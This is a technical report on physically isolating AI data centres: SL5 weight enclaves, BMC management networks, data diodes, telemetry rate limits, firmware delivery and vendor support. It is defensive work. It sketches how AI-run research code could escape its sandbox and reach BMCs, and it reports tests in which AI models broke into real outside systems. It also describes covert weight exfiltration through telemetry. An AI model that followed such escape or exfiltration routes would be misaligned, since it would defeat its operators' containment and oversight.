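In the SL5 design, the outer network, where staff do research and AI models run experiments, has no connection to any external network. It can cover several sites, joined by encrypted links. Each link needs at least two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. All the equipment, including the staff's workstations, must be in "Red Zones", rooms built to the US government's specifications for handling secret intelligence.

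The Weight Enclaves are inside this network and hold the most sensitive models and every machine that trains, runs or studies them. Each enclave has to fit in one building, and no network may join two enclaves. Only code that the operator has tested and cryptographically signed can run there, and programmers may not write and run code interactively. Hardware limits how much data can leave per second, so staff have to move larger amounts on encrypted disks.

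Thiergart and colleagues leave the limit itself to the operator, who should set it according to the size of the model. If a model's weights take up one terabyte, copying them out would take:

| Outbound limit | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days |
| 100 kilobits a second | 2.5 years |

The limit works even if nobody notices the thief, so it is more dependable than monitoring. But it protects only secrets that are much larger than the enclave's normal traffic. RAND has since extended its scale to algorithmic insights, the ideas behind a model, and warns that these can leak through channels as narrow as a conversation. Sabotage doesn't need outbound bandwidth, because a command telling a BMC to cut the power is tiny and travels inwards.

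Thiergart and colleagues call the enclaves "air-gapped", but each one accepts code and answers queries from the rest of the SL5 Network through a controlled boundary. By the stricter definition, each enclave is behind a gateway, and only the network as a whole has an air gap. The network's air gap in turn depends on the links between sites. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether any long-distance link can withstand an attack by a state, however many encryption devices protect it.

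### Where the BMCs would go

Version 0.1 has no rules for BMCs, management networks or hardware telemetry, partly because its scope is narrow. A full SL5 site would also need most of the controls in existing high-security government baselines, whose general rules would probably cover BMC passwords and patches. But BMCs meet the draft's own test for inclusion. An operator has to buy servers that already have a dedicated BMC port and a chip that checks the BMC's firmware, because neither is easy to add later.

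The biggest unanswered question is whether the management network belongs inside the enclave. A BMC can control its server, so the BMC of a server that holds model weights should be inside. But in NVIDIA's design, one pair of head nodes manages the whole cluster over one management network. If that network also served machines outside the enclave, it would be a second way into the enclave.

This matters because Thiergart and colleagues allow AI models to run research code outside the enclaves without full human review. The code has to stay in a confined environment with few privileges. If it escaped and gained administrator rights on a host, it could try to reach the BMC through the in-band command channel, and then the management network. An operator could close this route by giving each enclave its own head nodes and management switches. Any management link leaving the enclave would also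 need an outbound limit, or a thief could use it to bypass the main limit.

If each of the 2,304 compute trays in a 128-rack GB200 cluster sent 100 readings of 16 bytes every minute, telemetry would use about half a megabit a second, or half of a one-megabit limit. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving bandwidth by putting systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave and by summarising results before they leave. Both methods suit hardware monitoring. The full records could stay inside, and staff elsewhere on the SL5 Network could see a short list of alarms.

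**Firmware.** The draft's firmware rules cover AI accelerators such as GPUs. An accelerator must accept only firmware signed by its manufacturer, even if an attacker controls the host, and must support attestation. Thiergart and colleagues defer to existing frameworks for start-up checks on other components. One of these frameworks requires the checks only on components that support them, so an old BMC without that support could stay in use.

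Another accelerator rule would limit what an attacker could gain from a BMC. Accelerators must be able to deny the host access to their memory, whatever software the host runs. An attacker who moved from the BMC to the host could then turn the server off but not read the weights on the GPUs. Current products don't fully meet this rule. Thiergart and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs rely on a protected area of the CPU for their memory isolation. The PMFault experiment used the BMC to cause errors in an older protected area of this kind, Intel's SGX.

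The SL5 Standard requires all data from outside, which would include firmware updates, to wait in a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Software screens the data, and people review what the software flags. The screening looks mainly for material meant to manipulate AI models, such as poisoned training data. It also includes ordinary malware checks, but neither kind of check would stop genuine, signed firmware that has an undiscovered flaw. NIST's underlying control mentions hardware that enforces one-way flows, such as a data diode, but the SL5 Standard does not require it.

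**Vendors.** An isolated cluster has no external connections, so a vendor can't log in remotely or receive live telemetry. Its engineers can visit, but someone with the highest of the draft's five staff clearances has to escort them continuously and log what they do. Cameras, microphones and video calls are banned in Red Zones, so a visiting engineer couldn't show a fault to colleagues at head office. Thiergart and colleagues give no procedure for sending fault logs out to a vendor.

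Two cleared people must also be present in a Red Zone at all times. This takes 336 staff hours a week, or more than eight full-time staff, before holidays and illness. This strict physical security makes BMCs more useful, because a repair over the management network saves an escorted visit. An administrator could work from another city if her office were a Red Zone on the same network.

NVIDIA's GB200 design includes a link to the building's cooling and power systems, and that link would also have to stay inside the isolated network or be removed. Thiergart and colleagues leave open the related question of how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression that several Red Zones share.

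### Guidance that names BMCs

US agencies had written about BMCs in detail three years earlier. On 13 June 2023, CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to take publicly reachable management interfaces off the internet within 14 days or put an access check in front of them. CISA's guidance on the order, *BOD 23-02*, covers routers and firewalls as well as BMCs such as HPE's iLO and Dell's iDRAC.

CISA wanted that check to be on a separate device, in case the management interface itself had a flaw. The AMI flaw CVE-2024-54085, disclosed later, was of this kind and let attackers bypass the BMC's own login. But the order required much less than isolation. CISA accepted a firewall, a VLAN or an internal address as a fix, and one of its approved designs let the whole internal network reach the interfaces. An agency could therefore comply while leaving its BMCs reachable by any intruder on the office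 network.

A day later, the National Security Agency and CISA published joint advice for all organisations, as NSA (2023) announced. Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs* gives the details. Administrators should:

- replace default passwords and give each administrator a separate account
- put BMCs on their own VLAN and limit which machines can contact them
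- check for firmware updates every month or quarter
- capture the BMC's firmware on a schedule and inspect it for unexpected changes
- move sensitive work to servers that can audit their BMC's firmware.

CISA and the NSA also warned that a server's TPM may not cover the BMC. They advised organisations to patch and restrict even BMCs that nobody uses, because someone might connect one by accident, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA, NSA Share Guidance on Hardening Baseboard Management Controllers*.

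The NIST draft, published on 27 July 2026, is broader and less practical. Guo and Tomlinson start from NIST's earlier work on high-performance computing, the supercomputers that scientists use for simulations, because AI data centres have a similar structure. They divide a data centre into four zones:

| Zone | What it does |
|---|---|
| Computing | Trains and runs models |
| Data storage | Holds training data and models |
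| Access | Connects users, administrators and outside data sources |
| Management | Configures machines, and handles monitoring, logging and compliance |

BMCs connect to the management zone over out-of-band networks. Guo and Tomlinson rank firmware attacks among the most significant threats to AI data centres, and list ways to attack BMCs, including stealing passwords and moving from the BMC to the host. Their list comes from NVIDIA's article about its own audit, and they don't mention that CISA has since confirmed attacks on a BMC flaw.

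The SL5 Standard and the NIST draft recommend hardware roots of trust, human approval for actions with serious consequences, and "zero trust", which means checking every user and device each time instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. These general measures would help protect BMCs if operators applied them there. The MegaRAC flaw, for instance, came from trusting requests that seemed to come from the server's own host. An operator could also require human approval before a head node reflashes thousands of machines, though the draft's example is about releasing a model.

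The draft also leaves out physical security, staff, suppliers, and the power and cooling systems, which NIST plans to cover separately. For some high-security sites, Guo and Tomlinson suggest limiting the speed of traffic in and out. This resembles the SL5 limit, but they neither specify hardware enforcement nor link the limit to the size of a model.

*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a review of widely used security standards by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, deals most directly with the management plane. It found that none of the most common standards was designed for AI training. It calls the management plane a "blast radius multiplier" because an attacker who takes over BMCs or the software that controls them can spread across the whole cluster. The foundation would classify the management plane as a Tier-0 network, the label security teams use for systems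 that control everything else. That classification would make it hard to justify NVIDIA's design, in which the management plane shares switches with storage traffic.

The foundation also recommends vetting the companies that supply firmware. This is sensible but difficult because, as the foundation notes, so few vendors make AI hardware that buyers have little leverage. An operator who distrusted ASPEED's chips or NVIDIA's firmware would have trouble building a large cluster without them.

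### The four sets of advice compared

| | Thiergart and colleagues | Guo and Tomlinson | Foundation for American Innovation | NSA and CISA, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network | No external connections for the whole cluster; no rule for the management network | Out-of-band network described, but no rule | Isolate the management network and treat it as Tier-0 | A VLAN for BMCs |
| Access to BMCs | No specific rule; two-person approval for commands that the operator selects | No specific rule; zero trust in general | Harden the routes to BMCs | Separate accounts, strong passwords, few permitted machines |
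| Update route | Staging area and screening for all outside data | None given | Update practices to match the site's sensitivity | Regular checks; internet access only for the download |
| Logging | Outbound traffic, visitors and accelerator attestation | Broad monitoring by a security operations centre | Monitor the management plane where possible | Inspect BMC firmware and watch for changes |
| Vendor connection | None over a network; escorted visits | No specific rule | Vet firmware suppliers | Limit or block BMCs' internet access |

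The SL5 Standard describes the strongest outer barrier, while the 2023 advice is the most specific about BMCs. An operator could follow both, with two exceptions. The 2023 advice lets a BMC go online briefly to fetch an update, which an SL5 site could not allow. It also accepts a VLAN, but separate switches would be a better choice against a state attacker.

None of the four explains how staff at a site with no external connection should learn of a BMC flaw, get the fix and check it before installation. The staging area covers only the file's arrival. Staff would still have to follow each vendor's advisories from a connected computer, and after CVE-2024-54085 some server makers took more than a month to publish a fix.

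### Comments on the NIST draft

NIST accepted comments until 25 September 2026. In late August, its page for the publication listed only the July draft. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, warned companies not to ignore the draft just because it is voluntary, since earlier NIST publications, including SP 800-53, have become conditions of US government contracts. The firm also noted that the draft emphasises the duties of data centre operators more than those of tenants or model owners, and urged companies to ask for rules that are practical at scale. Wiley Rein helps companies write comments on drafts like this one, so it has an interest in encouraging them, but its point about contracts is well founded.

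If the final version kept the July text, it would require little more of operators for BMCs. Any significant burden would come from the later guidelines that NIST plans to base on it.

### The objection that SL5 costs too much

One argument against rules as strict as SL5 is their cost. Nevo supports SL5 in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* but estimates that full-scale facilities would need tens of billions of dollars. According to a summary of the forum post *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, the necessary research would take around five years. A company that spends heavily on security also falls behind rivals that don't.

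Isolation would also slow the work. Researchers couldn't experiment interactively with the most sensitive models, and the one-building rule could prevent companies from training a model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues concede that such training "may prove infeasible" under their rules, but suggest that sites might exchange training updates once a day on disks. Repairs would also be slower, because some hardware failures would require an escorted visit under the SL5 rules. Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware in large AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly.

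Nevo argues that the US should build the tools for SL5 without having to use them straight away. Building them does not in itself slow AI development, and a company or government could deploy them once a model became important enough. Thiergart and colleagues similarly want AI companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. They also argue that the most valuable use of frontier models will increasingly be research inside the company. If so, cutting a model off from customers would sacrifice less of its value than it does today.

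The argument from optionality is good for software and procedures but weaker for buildings and chips. A company can't shield a finished data centre or redesign its GPUs in six months, so it would have to pay for much of SL5 before knowing whether it needed it. Nevo proposes that the government share the cost, beginning with small pilot facilities that run models but don't train them. The argument about internal research also depends on companies earning less from customers in future, and a company that sells access to its best model would need to keep a copy outside the isolated network.

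The option is probably cheap for the management plane, because separate management switches, head nodes for each enclave and BMCs with a root of trust would cost little compared with the GPUs if the operator orders them with the cluster. The operator would also need monitoring and recovery software that works locally. A company that relied on a vendor's cloud for either would have to replace that service within the same six months.

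## A worked example: managing 10,000 isolated GPU servers

Neither of the 2026 drafts explains how staff would run an isolated cluster from day to day. Suppose a company trains AI models on 10,000 servers with eight GPUs each, all in one building. No cable or radio link connects any of the cluster's networks to an outside network, so the cluster is air-gapped in the strict sense. A copy of the company's best model takes up one terabyte. These figures and the later ones for this cluster are assumptions.

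Machines of about this size already run on isolated networks. El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has about 11,000 servers and moved to a classified network in 2025. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado, its supercomputer with NVIDIA GPUs, runs OpenAI's o3 model on a classified network. The laboratories' user guides explain how to move files in and out, but not how administrators manage the BMCs.

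| Function | Can it run wholly inside? | What crosses the boundary | Direction | How often | Means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power and console | Yes | Nothing | None | Never | Control room in the building |
| Health monitoring | Yes | Nothing, unless managers elsewhere want a summary | Out | Hourly | Slow one-way link |
| Alerts to off-site staff | No, but on-site staff can replace them | Short messages | Out | When something fails | Phone call or slow one-way link |
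| Firmware and drivers | Installation can, supply can't | Signed packages | In | Every quarter, plus urgent fixes | One-way link or new discs |
| Licences | Yes, between renewals | A request, then a licence file | Out, then in | Yearly | Reviewed text file, then the same route as firmware |
| Attestation | Yes | Reference files and lists of revoked certificates | In | Monthly, and with new firmware | Same route as firmware |
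| Vendor diagnosis | Partly | Selected logs, then advice and parts | Out, then in | Several times a day | Phone, reviewed text files, visits |

### Power, console and monitoring

The operator in the earlier example could still reset or reinstall a hung server, but only from a control room in the building. Someone has to be there at all times, which takes more than four full-time staff. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory has operations staff on duty around the clock.

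Most of the supporting services also run inside an ordinary cluster. *Modernizing the HPC System Software Stack* (Allen, Jacobsen and Roman, 2020) lists the services that supercomputers' own service nodes usually run, including logins, logs, job scheduling, operating system installation and the shared clock. The clock is easy to forget because it normally gets the time from the internet. If the servers' clocks drifted apart, staff could not line up logs from different machines, and valid security certificates might appear to have expired. A GPS receiver can supply the time without sending anything out, although someone nearby could broadcast a false signal. A cautious site could buy its own atomic clock instead.

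Allen and colleagues recommend keeping a cluster's configuration in text files with a history of every change. This is especially useful at an isolated site, which can't download a replacement after a disaster. They also recommend that only the BMC be able to write the server's firmware, and that the host have read access at most. This is a good rule for isolated clusters because an air gap doesn't protect the firmware from an intruder who is already on a host. The rule is hard to follow completely, because NVIDIA's GB200 procedure installs some network card firmware from the host.

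### What a data diode protects

If the company wants data to cross the boundary automatically, the usual tool is a data diode. Its hardware lets traffic pass in only one direction, and software can't change that. An administrator can also set a firewall to pass traffic one way, but an attacker who finds a flaw in the firewall's software can change the setting. A diode is still a network connection, so a cluster with one is no longer air-gapped in the strict sense.

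Story and den Besten (2026), in *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, built a data diode for about $70. They took two converters that turn network signals into light and ran a fibre from the transmitter of one to the receiver of the other. They put tape over the second converter's transmitter so it could not send light back. The first converter would not send unless it received a signal, so they used a splitter to return some of its own light to it. Commercial diodes can cost more than $100,000, which is partly why they are mainly found in nuclear power plants and classified government networks.

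The receiving computer can't reply, so it can't request lost data again. In the tests, netcat, a simple data-transfer program, completed only 94% of its transfers. Almost all the losses happened because the receiving program could not keep up. Three other programs, including one by Story and den Besten, worked reliably with the right settings. They send data more than once or add spare data for rebuilding missing pieces. The sender still cannot detect whether the data arrived, or even whether the receiving computer is on.

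What a diode protects depends on which way it points.

| Direction | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Into the cluster | Secrets leaving through the link | Malicious files, and instructions for malware that is already inside |
| Out of the cluster | Commands or malware entering through the link | Theft of anything the link has time to carry |

These guarantees come from two established computer security models, Bell–LaPadula for secrecy and Biba for protection against tampering. A site that installs one diode in each direction loses both guarantees. An attacker could send malware in through one diode, receive the malware's reports through the other, and reply with new instructions. This is still safer than an ordinary cable, because staff can inspect and slow the traffic in each direction separately.

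Organisations often use diodes for monitoring, but usually to send data into a more protected network. According to Owl Cyber Defense's *Aggregated One Way Data Transfer for CSfC Continuous Monitoring Systems*, an NSA programme for protecting classified data requires one-way devices for this when the monitoring data comes from several networks. The company's cluster is its most protected network, so telemetry to its head office would flow the other way. An outward diode would stop anyone at the head office from sending commands to the BMCs, but it would not stop a thief from sending the model out.

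### How much telemetry can safely leave

Suppose each server takes 1,000 readings every 10 seconds, and each reading takes up 16 bytes. The cluster then produces:

10,000 servers × 1,000 readings × 16 bytes ÷ 10 seconds = 16 million bytes a second

This is 128 megabits a second, which an ordinary office network cable could carry. A thief who controlled the computer that feeds the diode could send pieces of the model instead of readings. The whole one-terabyte model (10^12 bytes) would take 62,500 seconds to send, or about 17 hours.

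| What the link carries | Rate | Time to carry out 1 TB at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anything, through a gigabit diode with no limit | 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours |
| Every reading, every 10 seconds | 128 Mbit/s | 17 hours |
| Every reading, every 10 minutes | 2.1 Mbit/s | 43 days |
| A 200-byte summary of each server, every hour | 4.4 kbit/s | 57 years |

An outgoing one-way link therefore also needs a rate limit, as Thiergart and colleagues require for their Weight Enclaves. The company should set the limit based on what it needs to send. If it bought a gigabit diode and sent only hourly summaries, the thief could use the other 99.9996% of the capacity.

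A 200-byte hourly summary could use 8 bytes for the server's number and the time, and 16 bytes for each of the eight GPUs, leaving 64 bytes for fans, power supplies and the BMC. The full readings would stay inside, where the operators can look at them.

The limit has to be in hardware that the cluster's software can't change, because a thief who controlled the sending computer could otherwise raise it. A serial line physically fixed at 9,600 bits a second would be fast enough for the summaries. It carries 960 bytes a second, so sending a terabyte would take 33 years.

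If the company sent every summary three times in case some got lost, it would have to triple the limit, and a thief who sent each piece of the model only once could steal it in 19 years instead of 57. With the original limit, a thief who had to keep the summaries believable to avoid notice, and could hide stolen data in only a tenth of each one, would need 570 years.

At 4.4 kilobits a second, a thief could still send out a 100-kilobyte document describing a new training method in three minutes, and a password in less than a second. The company could reduce this risk by having a separate computer check that each summary has the expected format and plausible values, but a patient thief could still hide a few bytes at a time in the last digits of the temperatures.

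### Alerts to staff at home

A specialist who gets an automatic alert at home can't log in to an isolated cluster to fix the problem. The alert can only prompt her to come to the site, so it is much less useful than in a connected cluster. An operator in the control room could phone her instead, which needs no link from the cluster and lets the operator decide what to say. A site with staff on duty at all hours can therefore manage without sending automatic alerts off site.

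If the company still wants alarms by text message, it can send them through the same slow diode as the summaries to an outside computer that forwards them. At the limit of 10 kilobits a second, one 200-byte alarm would take less than a fifth of a second to send. But if a power failure made all 10,000 servers raise an alarm, the last one would arrive about 27 minutes after the first, so the software should combine alarms with a common cause into one message, such as "hall 3 has lost power".

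With a one-way link, the outside computer also can't check whether a lack of messages means that the cluster is healthy or that the link has failed. If the hourly summaries stop arriving, someone can phone the control room to find out.

### Bringing in firmware, drivers and licences

The cluster can't make its own firmware, so staff have to keep bringing it in. Suppose there are four regular updates a year and four urgent ones. For each update, staff would:

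1. Download the packages on a connected computer. NVIDIA's air-gap tool can collect the ones that belong to Mission Control.
2. Check the makers' signatures, and compare each file's checksum with one from a different source.
3. Scan the files and move them inside, on a new disc or through an inward diode.
4. Install them on 20 test servers and run ordinary work there for several days.
5. Install them on the other servers in batches, then use attestation to confirm which firmware each server is running.

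Step 2 should use a modern checksum. NVIDIA tells administrators to verify the MD5 checksum of the Base Command Manager installer, but MD5 is a poor defence against deliberate tampering because researchers have known since 2004 how to make two different files with the same MD5 checksum.

The work on the servers is manageable. A 500-gigabyte set of files would take just over an hour to pass through a gigabit diode. If each server were out of service for 30 minutes and the staff updated 200 servers at a time, they would finish in about 25 hours. Eight updates a year would take each server out of service for a total of four hours. A training run that uses the whole cluster would stop when any batch went offline, so the staff might prefer to update everything at once between runs.

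Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory uses both methods of moving files. Users can send files from its open computers to its classified ones through an automatic one-way link, which can take up to a terabyte and usually delivers in 10 to 15 minutes. For very large transfers, staff copy the files to tape and carry it across. The laboratory makes users responsible for keeping out viruses and other malicious files. That rule may be acceptable for researchers' data files, but it would be weak for BMC firmware because one bad file could affect every server.

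Story and den Besten describe moving data on USB drives as cumbersome and insecure. A drive that is carried in and out of the building acts as a two-way connection, and a four-terabyte drive could carry out four copies of the company's model. A modified USB stick can also register as a keyboard and enter commands. The company could reduce both risks by using only new write-once discs, logging each one, and keeping every disc in the building once it has gone in. An insider could still break these rules, so the company would also need searches at the door.

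None of this stops a malicious update with a genuine signature, because a signature shows who signed a file, not whether it is safe. In 2020, attackers put a backdoor into updates for Orion, a network monitoring program. Its maker, SolarWinds, signed the updates, and up to 18,000 customers installed them. An air gap would have helped those customers, because the backdoor had to contact its makers over the internet to get instructions. But malware can also carry its own instructions, such as an order to destroy the servers' firmware on a certain date. Staff would not discover that order on test servers unless they set the clocks past that date.

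An isolated site could wait before installing non-urgent updates, in case other customers find a problem first. Waiting is safer for an isolated cluster than a connected one, since outside attackers can't directly reach the unpatched flaws. A delay of a few weeks would not have been enough in the SolarWinds case, though, because the backdoor went unnoticed for about nine months.

Licences are easier. Administrators use an NVIDIA website to generate licence files for Base Command Manager, the InfiniBand management software and the network monitoring program NetQ. The request file for an offline licence is short enough to read in full before it leaves. The main risk is forgetting a renewal, so the control room should track expiry dates. HPE's *Locked down by design* (2025) says that HPE's air-gapped private cloud can run indefinitely without an internet connection, while the large public cloud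 companies typically rely on periodic access to check licences. A buyer can test this sales claim about HPE's system by disconnecting it and setting its clock forward.

Attestation needs the least extra work. The site can run its own verifier if staff bring in the reference files and certificate revocation lists along with the firmware.

### Sending a fault to the vendor

Vendor support is the hardest function to isolate because it depends on data leaving the cluster. If each server has a fault that needs the vendor's help once every five years, the cluster would have 2,000 cases a year, or five or six a day. For most of them, the operator could phone the vendor with an error code and a serial number and get a replacement part, but the difficult cases would require sending the vendor logs.

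The laboratories strictly control anything that leaves. At Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, only text files can go from the classified computers to the open ones by the normal route. A reviewer who knows the subject checks each file for secrets, and a second reviewer has to agree. For data about the computers themselves, the computing centre expects the first reviewer to be a system administrator who understands the data. Staff then send the approved file out on tape, which takes another hour or two. Users also need their division leader's permission to send files out, which they must renew every year.

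This works for a page of results but not for full server logs. A 5-megabyte log has about 800,000 words, which would take a reviewer about 53 hours to read at 250 words a minute. If the company copied these rules, it would have to cut each log to the part the vendor needs. A program could do this by passing only fields with a known format, such as error codes, temperatures and part numbers, and a person could then read the result. The program should leave out fields that look random, such as memory addresses, because a reviewer could not tell whether a thief had hidden data in them.

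Binary diagnostic files, which only the vendor's programs can read, would have to stay inside the cluster. The company could ask the vendor for a version of those programs that runs there, or ask it to send an engineer. Faulty parts that might hold data or passwords should also stay in the building, so the company would need a contract that lets it keep them.

Before isolating El Capitan, Livermore did the work that involved the vendor most. According to *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* (LeGendre and Bertsch, 2025), HPE's staff had installed the compute servers by May 2024, and the first users worked on an unclassified network. The laboratory accepted the machine in October 2024 and moved it to the classified network in March 2025. HPE could therefore run its tests, and presumably fix early faults, without the restrictions of a classified network.

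The company could do the same and run less sensitive work in the meantime. However, an attacker could alter firmware during the open period, and the altered firmware would then be inside the air gap. Before isolating the cluster, staff should reinstall the firmware on every component and check it with attestation where supported.

### Connections that nobody planned

An air gap can fail by accident. In several cybersecurity tests that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, a misconfiguration left the test machines connected to the internet, and AI models whose instructions described a simulation broke into real outside systems.

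Moore (2026) argues in *Mind the Gap* that network maps show the intended network, which almost never matches the real one. Any machine connected to two networks can become a route between them. The table applies Moore's examples to the company's cluster.

| Connection | How it arises | How to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Server on two networks | Staff add a second network cable to move data from an old system, and leave it there afterwards | Remove temporary cables before closing the project |
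| Shared BMC port | A settings change puts the BMC on the host's network | Buy servers with a dedicated port, and check the setting regularly |
| Support laptop | An engineer plugs a laptop into a server while it is still using Wi-Fi or a phone's data connection | Provide laptops that stay on site and have no radios |
| Cellular modem | A device that gives access to the servers' text consoles has a mobile connection as a backup | Open the equipment and remove the modem |
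| Vendor's support tunnel | An appliance calls its maker and keeps the connection open | Refuse it in the contract, or choose another product |

A laptop may have more network interfaces than its owner expects. Moore counted 28 on a standard MacBook, some of them virtual. The company may have agreed to the vendor's tunnel in a support contract, so removing it could mean losing the support.

A Linux server on two networks does not forward traffic between them by default. Moore points out that installing container software turns forwarding on without leaving a log entry. In Moore's example, the software also adds a firewall rule that blocks forwarded traffic, but a single later change to that rule could open a route between the networks. This affects NVIDIA's design because the administrators' service servers run containers and are on both the in-band and management networks.

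The link to the building's cooling and power systems needs the same attention. Moore found 6,611 devices on the public internet that relay messages to building or industrial equipment, with 101,933 other devices behind them. Only the relaying device's address is visible to a firewall. If the building's controls were connected to their installer, the GPU cluster might be reachable through them, even with no direct outside connection of its own.

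A shared port would let anyone on the host's network, including any intruder, try to reach the BMC. It would not by itself break the air gap, since the host and the BMC are both inside it.

Story and den Besten's experiment incidentally shows how traffic can bypass a diode. They also joined their two test computers with an ordinary cable, so that one could control the other, and connected both to the university's network. This was reasonable in a laboratory, where they were measuring lost data and had nothing to protect. In a real installation, a technician might add the same cable for convenience, and the diode would no longer protect anything.

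Operators can search for such connections by comparing the cryptographic keys that servers and other devices use to identify themselves. If the same key appears at addresses on two networks, one machine may be connected to both. Moore has released a free tool, runZeroHound, that looks for these matches. In a GPU cluster it could raise many false alarms, because machines installed from one copied image may share a key. The search also finds only devices that answer on the networks it covers, so it would miss a modem connected to a server's serial port.

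The most dependable measure is to keep outside networks out of the server halls, because a technician can't plug a server into the office network by mistake if the room has no socket for it. Staff could also scan for radio signals and try to reach an outside address from each network. They should repeat these checks after every vendor visit.

### When the management network fails too

Isolation makes repairs slower. The best-known example is the outage on 4 October 2021 at Facebook, now Meta, even though the company was not isolated. It was offline for about six hours. According to Facebook (2021), engineers doing routine maintenance issued a command to assess the capacity of the network that joins the company's data centres, and the command disconnected all of them. An auditing program should have blocked the command, but it had a bug.

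Facebook's DNS servers then withdrew from the internet because they could no longer reach the data centres. The loss of DNS also broke many of the internal tools that engineers use to investigate faults. The out-of-band network was down too, so Facebook had to send engineers to the data centres. Security measures slowed the repair, because the buildings were hard to enter and the equipment was hard to modify even with physical access.

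The company's isolated cluster would be better prepared in one respect, since its operators already work in the building. But if a bad command cut the management network, they would lose access to 10,000 BMCs at once, with no engineers elsewhere to log in by another route. The control room should therefore have a connection to the main management switches that works when the management network is down, such as a direct cable to each switch's console port. Staff should also be able to read the passwords and repair instructions when the cluster's login and name services are down, for example from paper copies in a safe.

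The site also needs a fast way to admit the right people, because an outage lasts longer if a specialist has to wait for a security escort at night. Emergency procedures that skip security checks would be an obvious target for an intruder, so it is better to keep enough cleared staff on call.

Switching everything back on at once can cause further damage. Facebook restored its services gradually because power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden rise could have harmed electrical systems. If each of the 10,000 servers drew 10 kilowatts, the cluster would draw 100 megawatts. Operators who started 100 servers every 30 seconds would add about one megawatt at a time and finish in 50 minutes. Facebook credited its smooth restart to regular drills in which staff take a whole data centre or region offline. An isolated site could practise on one hall at a time.

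Facebook judged that better everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare accident. That tradeoff is probably also worthwhile for a cluster that holds a very valuable model, but less clearly so for one that serves customers, who would notice every extra hour of an outage.

### One team, several sites

Suppose the company builds two more clusters of the same size in other cities. If the three sites are completely separate, each needs its own specialists, reviewers and firmware deliveries. The company could instead join them with encrypted links and treat them as one isolated network.

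The US nuclear weapons laboratories connect their classified computers across sites. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory tells its users how to log in from one of its classified computers to one at Los Alamos, about 1,500 km away, and how to copy files between them. Users who have already authenticated at Livermore don't need to enter another password. The classified network that joins the laboratories runs at 100 gigabits a second, according to a Livermore poster. The laboratories also share supercomputers, including Venado, which serves researchers from all of them.

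This arrangement is convenient for research but would be risky for a management plane. A link of 100 gigabits a second carries a terabyte in 80 seconds, fast enough for an intruder at the least secure site to copy the model from either of the other two. If one login also gave access to the head nodes at all three sites, a single stolen account could shut down 30,000 servers.

The company could keep most of the benefit with a much slower link. Each site would have its own head nodes, BMC accounts and store of firmware, and no BMC could reach another site. Specialists at any of the three sites could log in to the others' control servers through a jump host, and commands that affect many machines would need separate approval. Text commands need very little capacity, but full telemetry from one site needs 128 megabits a second, so the link should carry summaries, and detailed readings only for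 servers that a specialist is investigating.

Sharing would also reduce the work of bringing in updates, because staff at one site could check a package and send it to the others, or carry it on a disc if the link is too slow. They should install it at one site first and wait before updating the rest, because an update that disabled the BMCs at all three sites on the same day would leave the company with no working cluster.

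Each site still needs enough trained people to operate on its own. If the link failed, as Facebook's did, operators at each site would have to restart servers, replace parts and restore the management network without help from the specialists in the other two cities.
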